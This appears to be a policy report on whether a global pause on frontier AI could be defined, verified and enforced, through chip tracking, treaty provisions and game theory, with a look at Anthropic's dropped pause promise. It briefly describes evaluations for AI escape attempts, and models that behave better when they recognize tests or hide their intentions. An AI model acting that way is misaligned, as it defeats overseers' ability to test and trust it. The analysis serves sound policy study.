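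Current proposals often don't specify what evidence would be enough to end a pause. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (June 2026), Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore criticizes an Anthropic report on these grounds. Hahn reads the report as calling for a worldwide pause and asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" Hahn wants to know what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would need to understand the inside of a model, and which institutions would have to exist. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who judges, but did not supply the answers.

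Some people have proposed narrower conditions for ending a pause. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models' parameters and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the condition as readiness in both security and alignment. Security is easier to check than alignment, because a government can hire skilled attackers to try to steal the parameters. Irving suggests that a company pausing alone could resume training if others do not follow its example.

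A usable criterion would have to settle several practical points before the halt begins. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a halt to frontier training.

| What the criterion must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| What may resume | Training runs up to three times as large as the largest so far |
| What evaluators test | The most capable existing model, working as a large group of agents |
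| What result is good enough | No escape attempts in 3,000 varied trials, and auditors find nine out of ten faults that others have planted in copies of the model |
| Who does the testing | Evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays, with access to parameters and training data |
| Who decides, and when | A named regulator, within 60 days and with published reasons |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear | The halt continues, and the regulator states what further evidence it needs |
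| What happens if no company passes | The legislature votes after 18 months on whether to continue |

If the next step is limited to a threefold increase, nobody has to prove that all future AI will be safe. The final vote protects against a halt that continues only because nobody has the job of ending it.

The trials in the example would provide only modest evidence. If a model makes no escape attempt in 3,000 independent trials, evaluators can be about 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1 in 1,000. A company that runs a million similar tasks a day could still see up to a thousand attempts. The example includes planted faults because a model that recognizes the tests may also behave better in them than elsewhere. If auditors regularly miss faults that their colleagues planted, a clean report on the real model is very weak evidence that it has no faults.

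## Could a moratorium be checked and enforced?

A halt that nobody can check is the clearest case of a false sense of control. If a government announces that training has stopped but cannot check whether it has, the public may relax while companies carry on. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't explain how to verify it. David Manheim, a participant in the debate that Alexander described, wrote that year that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, much less enforce one.

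Two proposals from 2025 describe how a moratorium could be checked, mainly by controlling chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has provisions ranging from chip factories to military strikes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out eleven mechanisms that would together form a "Compute Pause Button". One of its authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

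### Why inspectors would start with chips

Chips are easier to track than ideas or data, because inspectors can count them and people can't copy them almost for free. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a few factories to the data centers that use them, although China is building its own supply chain.

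Large groups of chips also need a lot of power. Nvidia's H100 chip, which MIRI's researchers use as their unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, so a data center with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Analysts can spot the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of such a site in satellite images.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and an inspector could not find those through official sales records.

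### What the draft treaty would require

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits quickly, subject to a veto by either country. The draft sets four main limits, which it describes as best guesses.

| What the treaty limits | Limit | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
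| New training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Slightly below the compute of near-frontier models in August 2025, to leave a margin for better methods |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ operations | 50 to 100 models were already over 10²⁴, and nobody can recall the open-weight ones, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
| Smaller training runs | Approval needed above 10²² operations | Models of this size have seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists would not reach it by accident |
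| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100s or their equivalent in one cluster | They cost about $500,000 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations |

Before a run of more than 10²² operations, a developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train a model with 1/50,000 of Grok 4's compute. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

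Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and a chip would stay on the register until its destruction was certified. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

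Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing, since the treaty lets companies keep running existing models. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster when training a model than when running one for users, so slow cables between groups of chips would hinder training while allowing ordinary use. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

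The limits on research cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research the technical body had prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

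Each country would also use its own satellites and intelligence services, and members would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Given credible evidence of a secret project, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious gap because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule appears to let either country block a finding that it had broken the treaty. If one country refused an inspection, the other would be alarmed but still would not know what was in the building.

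The first penalties would come from domestic law and fall on individuals and companies. The council could demand extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data center, and the other members would have agreed not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

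These measures could work against a small country, but a military strike on the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The harshest penalty is therefore least believable against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

### How the "pause button" differs

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite thresholds from other regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, and do not propose their own. A cluster that fast would contain about 100,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times as many as MIRI would allow outside monitored sites.

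Like MIRI's researchers, Al Ramiah and colleagues accept compute as an indirect measure of danger because regulators can check it before a model exists. An expert panel would lower the compute threshold whenever a new model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less compute. MIRI's researchers would also revise their limits, but they want to restrict the research that makes revisions necessary. Al Ramiah and colleagues' approach interferes less with science, but inspectors have to watch more sites as the threshold falls.

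The other main difference is that Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build the limits into the hardware. In one design, a tamper-proof case holds each AI chip together with a small supervising processor, which counts the chip's operations and attaches a digital receipt to each result. An auditor could add up the receipts to calculate how much compute went into the finished model. The processor could also stop a run that was about to exceed its limit.

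A simpler design gives each chip a license for a fixed number of operations. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the regulator issues a new one. The regulator could halt chips that customers had already bought by no longer issuing licenses, which is the closest either proposal comes to a direct way of pausing development.

They also propose that governments limit how many AI chips factories can make, as the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Cloud companies would have to check the identity and plans of their largest customers, as banks do.

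### Which verification tools exist?

The most useful tools for a halt today are ones that governments already use for other purposes. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites to help check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The tools designed for AI chips are less advanced. The development times below are 2025 estimates by Al Ramiah and colleagues, based partly on earlier studies.

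| Tool | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use for other purposes | Can miss small clusters |
| Inspections, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | The host country must let inspectors in |
| Export controls on chips | In force | Smuggling |
| Chip licenses through software updates | Adaptable from existing features, within a year | A skilled government could probably defeat them |
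| Limits on connections between chips | Adaptable from existing equipment, under a year | New training methods need less communication |
| Locks that keep a model from running elsewhere | Research, 1 to 5 years | The developer can still misuse its own model |
| Tamper-proof counters of operations | Concept, several years | Makers must redesign chips or refit old ones |

Meeting the estimate of "within a year" would depend on funding and on chipmakers' cooperation. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that chip controls able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years. MIRI's researchers wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since then. In the 2026 version of *An International Agreement*, they still expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips at first, so a halt that began now would depend on on-site inspections.

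### What could the inspectors miss?

MIRI's researchers think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and intelligence services can probably locate ones of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how long it would need to break the rule. The treaty's researchers assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the time in seconds is roughly:

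time ≈ operations / (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

The table applies this to three thresholds: MIRI's ban, the Sanders-Casar pause, and the estimated compute of Grok 4.

| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 16 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 160 years |

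A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks, but would need 16 years to match Grok 4. A halt near the current frontier would therefore be much easier to check. Inspectors would only have to find big data centers, whereas enforcing MIRI's lower limit would also mean searching universities and small businesses. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to find all the clusters it covers, but the schedule in its appendix doesn't reach the smallest ones until the second year.

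Inspections get harder each year as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls by two-thirds annually, inspectors who now look for clusters of 16 chips would have to look for clusters of about five in a year and two in two years. Eventually ordinary home computers would have enough compute. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

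Developers might also divide a training run among many sites, each of which looks too small to matter. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it could train large models with about a hundredth of the usual communication between sites and get similar results. This weakens any rule that relies on slow connections to prevent distributed training, and inspectors would have to compare records from many sites instead of checking each one alone.

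Research is harder to monitor than hardware. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Officials could keep in touch with that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the draft acknowledges that a project to find a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

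One of their assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously able to speed up work on creating superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. AI systems have since taken over much of the work in AI research. Inspectors enforcing a ban on that research today would have to know what people are asking the models to do, which is far more intrusive than reading a power meter.

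Even perfect inspections would show only that every developer had stayed below the limit, not that the limit is safe, so a government could still have a false sense of control. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty treats any unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Testing finished models would not prove the limit safe either, because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

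### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

Belrose thinks a worldwide pause would probably fail, but fears that if it succeeded, the authority able to stop every country from building AI might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Belrose put the chance of this at 30% to 40% if such an effort worked, and the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1% to 2%. On those figures, a successful pause would be far more dangerous than misaligned AI. Someone who shares Irving's estimate of about 50% for human extinction could accept Belrose's figure for tyranny and still want the pause.

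In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett expects an indefinite pause either to collapse or to need ever harsher pressure. He considers it much worse than a brief pause and probably harmful on balance.

Manheim replied to critics that a moratorium would not stop AI forever. Manheim's proposed regulator would loosen its rules as experts became confident about particular kinds of AI. Manheim also pointed out that if such efforts failed, as Belrose expected, they would not produce a tyranny. That is right, but Belrose was worried about tyranny if they succeeded. Manheim's version is safer only if the regulator does loosen its rules.

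The same disagreement came up at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he used to favor narrow technical rules but said that companies had blocked them for years. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and spend the pause making them more secure. Narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would be exempt. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcement would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

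Hodak's warning is exaggerated at first for the pause that Hendrycks described. Few data centers are large enough for the biggest training runs, and inspectors could visit them without watching the general public. The warning becomes more plausible the longer the pause lasts. After several years of better chips and methods, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of computers, restrict research, or accept that the pause no longer worked.

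The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments could misuse its tools, which include central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. It argues that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Readers who think superintelligence is far off, or that governments could regulate it without a halt, will find this argument less persuasive.

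Their other reply is that democracies already accept similar controls. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Governments could also limit the inspectors' powers by law and require them to work openly.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works well for data centers but less well for research. Inspectors at a power plant hardly affect anybody else's freedom, and inspectors at a large computing site could be similar. The nearest precedent for restricting research is the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, most of whom work on harmless things.

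The nuclear comparison also raises doubts about whether safeguards succeed. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that the world had five recognized nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. It mainly credits American protection of allies with stopping others. MIRI's researchers acknowledge these failures, and believe that a single country building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. So the nuclear record supports their claim that inspections are possible in a free society, but a treaty that failed as often would not achieve what they want.

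### Which kinds of halt could governments check today?

A ban on new data centers would be the easiest to check, because anyone with satellite images can watch a building site. New chips inside an existing building are harder to detect from outside, and the ban would not stop companies from training models in the data centers they already have.

A government could also verify a halt to the largest training runs within its own borders if it had the legal power to enter data centers, read their records and question staff. Most of the difficulty Brookings foresaw came from letting companies certify themselves instead. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but less so about domestic ones.

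The United States and China could probably verify an agreement to stop training at about the scale of Grok 4, if each let the other's inspectors into its large data centers. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need 19 months for one such run, which would give intelligence services time to find it. Confidence in verification would fall as training methods improved, so the agreement might be verifiable for a year or two and then need lower limits. No government has accepted such inspections, and without them each side could see the other's buildings but not what the chips inside were doing.

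Governments could not currently verify MIRI's full treaty, mainly because it covers small clusters and limits research. A ban based on what a system could do, such as the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement, would be even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists. Outsiders cannot confirm that a company has kept a promise to pause unless the company lets them in.

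Governments could make a moratorium easier to check and enforce without deciding to halt anything. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may be losing the ability to restrain AI, but could keep the option open at fairly low cost if they acted soon. MIRI's researchers would start by recording where AI chips are and funding work on chips that can report how they are used. The total computing power of AI chips more than triples each year, so governments that waited a year to start a register would have over three times as much computing power to locate.

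## Would rival companies and countries keep to it?

Inspectors can find out whether a rival has stopped training large models, but they can't give it a reason to stop. Many critics of a moratorium think rivals have no reason to, because anyone who continues while the others halt takes the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone halt than that everyone race. Whether AI fits this description depends largely on how dangerous the race is.

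### When does halting make sense?

Suppose two rivals each choose to race or to halt. Winning the race is worth *V*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets *V*/2 on average. If both halt, each gets *R*, the value of carrying on safely with the AI they already have. A race ends in disaster with probability *p*, in which case both sides lose *L*, even if one of them had halted. A side that halts alone gets nothing if the race ends well.

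If the rival halts, a side gets *R* by halting too and (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* by racing. Halting is the better answer when

*p* ≥ (*V* − *R*) / (*V* + *L*)

With *V* = 10, *R* = 6 and *L* = 30, that is 4/40, or 10%. If the rival races, racing is the better response, because the danger is the same whether or not the other side races too, and racing gives it an even chance of the prize.

| Outcome for one side | Risk of disaster 5% | Risk of disaster 20% |
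|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival halts | 8 | 2 |
| Both halt | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 3.25 | −2 |
| It halts and the rival races | −1.5 | −6 |

At a 5% risk, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty would need penalties to deter cheating. At a 20% risk, a side that expects its rival to halt does best by halting too, and no penalty is needed. This is called an assurance game. Two governments could still both race because neither trusts the other, and end up with −2 each instead of 6.

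The trust they need depends on the danger. If a side thinks its rival will halt with probability *q*, it should halt when

*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V* / [2*R* + 2*pL* − (1 − *p*)*V*]

At a 15% risk of disaster, each side must be at least 68% confident that the other will halt. The required confidence falls to 50% at a 20% risk and to about 30% at a 30% risk. Imperfect inspections may therefore be good enough if both sides believe the risk is high.

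Inspections don't help if the two sides disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. If one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the second will race, and the first will race because it expects the second to.

The example also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. A lone racer might take more care, since nobody is close behind. If two racers create a 20% risk, halting alone is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to below about 7%.

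### What changes when one side is ahead?

The game-theoretic paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, from May 2026, allows for a leader and a follower. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has four main variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
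- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

A side that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing avoids that risk but makes the side less likely to win. Both sides race when *C* is low and pause when it is very high. In between, they may both pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking.

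The paper's formulas give the following minimum values of *C*. Unless otherwise noted, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1).

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
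| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | Any value | 1.4 |
| Follower, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, and makes the follower less willing. If both sides set *C* at 2 in the last two rows, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Anyone who expects a catastrophe to mean extinction would presumably set *C* far above most of these figures. But governments act on the cost they perceive, and the paper concludes that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". It predicts that this room will grow, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onward. These show growing concern, but nobody has measured *C* for any government, so the paper can't show how close the US or Chinese government is to a threshold.

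The model also makes pausing look more attractive than a real halt would be. A side that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence with maximum safety and can still win, whereas a moratorium would allow nobody to win. The authors name other simplifications, including a single decision instead of a long series, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

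Anthropic had the best-known unilateral promise to stop until 24 February 2026, when it removed the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

The company's reason was competition. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense when "competitors are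 blazing ahead".

The new policy still promises delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

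These are sensible strategies for an assurance game, since Anthropic would stop when it would lose little by stopping or when its rivals are being careful too. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that led it to change the policy. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

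Anthropic also judges whether either condition holds, and it may know little about its rivals. If one competitor keeps its safety work secret, Anthropic can't have strong evidence about all of them. Several companies could adopt the same policy in good faith and all continue development, each waiting for strong evidence about the others.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk too high while justifying a release would have less effect.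 They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favorably. An escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

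Others are less forgiving. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and thought the original text had clearly presented itself as unconditional. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

This episode is an example of a false sense of control. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was. The promise protected the public less than people thought. There is less evidence that this belief led anyone to neglect better measures. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them when writing rules.

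Companies sometimes pause on their own. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training. But OpenAI had an immediate security problem to fix, and by early September it had released another model. Pausing until alignment research catches up would be a much greater sacrifice, and OpenAI's pause doesn't show that a company would do that alone.

### What have Washington and Beijing said?

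Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and President Trump responded the next day. He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that critics were raising "things that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies regard the industry's warnings as overblown or self-serving, while Congress remains divided.

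In the example's terms, Trump thinks *p* is low and expects to win *V*, so better inspections would not persuade him to pause. The leader in the Leuven paper has good reason to pause because it can still win while pausing, but Trump thinks slowing down means giving up the win.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interest (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He was answering a question about an essay in which Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, proposed a slowdown and wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote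 use of foreign data centers (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Guo's remark therefore doesn't show that China would refuse an equal halt, though Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also quotes Guo as calling for "open and inclusive development", which doesn't endorse stopping. The terms on offer would have kept China behind. In the worked example, if a mutual halt is worth only 3 to the follower instead of 6, the follower accepts it only when the risk of disaster is at least 17.5%.

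Chip controls protect the American lead, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China less reason to join a moratorium. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Their governments had agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they established one to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may train. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports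 that Xi said AI must develop under human control.

The day after the White House announced the channel, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). The new dialogue was still due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

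An incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. If a Chinese system attacked American networks without orders, Beijing could say so before Washington treated the attack as deliberate. Regular talks might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which a halt would require. Neither measure restrains development, and Trump indicated within a day of the September announcement that it was not a step toward a pause.

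### Is commitment the real obstacle?

In June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and promised research on how to verify a pause. Milton Mueller replied for the Internet Governance Project that better techniques wouldn't solve the problem. Mueller had worked on a plan for a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it. Mueller expects the same problem with any institution that requires countries to share data and perhaps lose a competitive advantage.

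According to an earlier passage that Mueller quotes from the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would be unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to open their software and hardware to inspection. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, the others could not make it comply.

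So far events support Mueller on commitment, since no government has offered to stop. The argument about cheating assumes a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't always apply. States that launch cyberattacks benefit from hiding their involvement, so they have good reason to keep an attribution body weak. But if two rival governments both believed that an AI race carried a 20% risk of disaster, neither would gain by cheating on a halt or need to punish the other. Each would need only enough warning to resume work if the other did. Mueller doubts that AI will improve itself until it escapes control, and someone with that view will naturally see a prisoner's dilemma.

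Five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are similarly skeptical. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) expects no major state to restrict itself voluntarily, and warns that a pause led by companies could become a tool of rivalry between states. The researchers also look more closely at Anthropic's motives. They note that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before its June call for a pause, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the call, it released two new models. They also describe Anthropic's work for American intelligence agencies, and observe that its ban on mass surveillance covers only people in the United States.

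The timing of the listing proves little, since a company can profit from a warning that is also true. The new releases are harder to interpret. Anthropic had asked for a collective pause and said that stopping alone would achieve much less, so it broke no promise by releasing a model. But while everyone is racing, a company that would sincerely join a halt and one that never would both keep releasing models, so rivals can't tell them apart by their releases. Rivals would learn more from something an insincere company would avoid, such as admitting foreign inspectors before anyone else did.

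The Fudan article suggests how an American company's appeal sounds to informed readers in China, though it is not a statement of Chinese policy. If officials share that suspicion, they will consider an American halt unlikely.

### What would a halt by one company or country control?

A company that halts alone controls only its own next model. While the company holds off training it, the model can't escape, and nobody can steal or misuse it. But customers keep using the models already on sale, rivals keep training, and employees who disagree with the halt can join them. The halt delays the frontier by at most the company's lead over its rivals, and not at all if the company was behind.

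The indirect effect could be larger. If a leading company stopped and published the evidence that had alarmed it, it might persuade others that the risk was 20% rather than 5%, which would change the game in the worked example. Skeptical engineers at rival companies would need to be able to check the evidence. Otherwise, people would look for a commercial motive, as the Fudan researchers did in June.

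A national halt would do much more. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. A law binding all American companies would remove that pressure among them, even if China did nothing. The U.S. government has also shown that it can act against a single developer. Fudan University recounts that three days after Anthropic released Fable and a companion model, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to both, and the company withdrew them from all customers.

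An American halt would not stop Chinese developers. If they kept up their pace, the halt would delay the frontier by roughly four months, and then China would lead. That estimate is based on the gap in early 2026 between the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat without new American models to learn from, and export controls would still limit their chips. The United States could use those months for safety research, but a longer halt would depend on how the Chinese government responded.

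A Chinese halt would hold back many of the strongest open-weight models. It would not slow American work on the most advanced models, though it would weaken Trump's main argument for refusing to slow down.

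## What happened when other technologies were put on hold?

No government has halted frontier AI, but scientists and governments have halted other technologies, and some halts held even between rivals. Matthew Barnett, the critic of indefinite AI pauses, sorts past moratoria by whether they ended. Some soon did, such as the 1974 halt to certain genetic experiments and the 2014 halt to U.S. funding for some virus research. Others became indefinite bans, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the genes of human embryos.

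Barnett fears that an AI pause would also become entrenched, even if its supporters meant it to be short. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. A legislature might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause, or write rules so strict that nobody could meet them. He thought it would be natural to keep extending a pause, because nobody can prove that an AI system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. The longer the pause lasted, the more AI capabilities would jump when it ended, so governments would become more reluctant to lift it. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, could also take over the campaign and keep the ban in place.

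### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some worried about creating a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and the other combined self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Most other molecular biology continued.

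The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have kept to it. Few of them had money at stake, and a biologist who ignored it would have had trouble publishing the results. Some did resent safety precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that at a 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that they would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, and said researchers should accept some risk.

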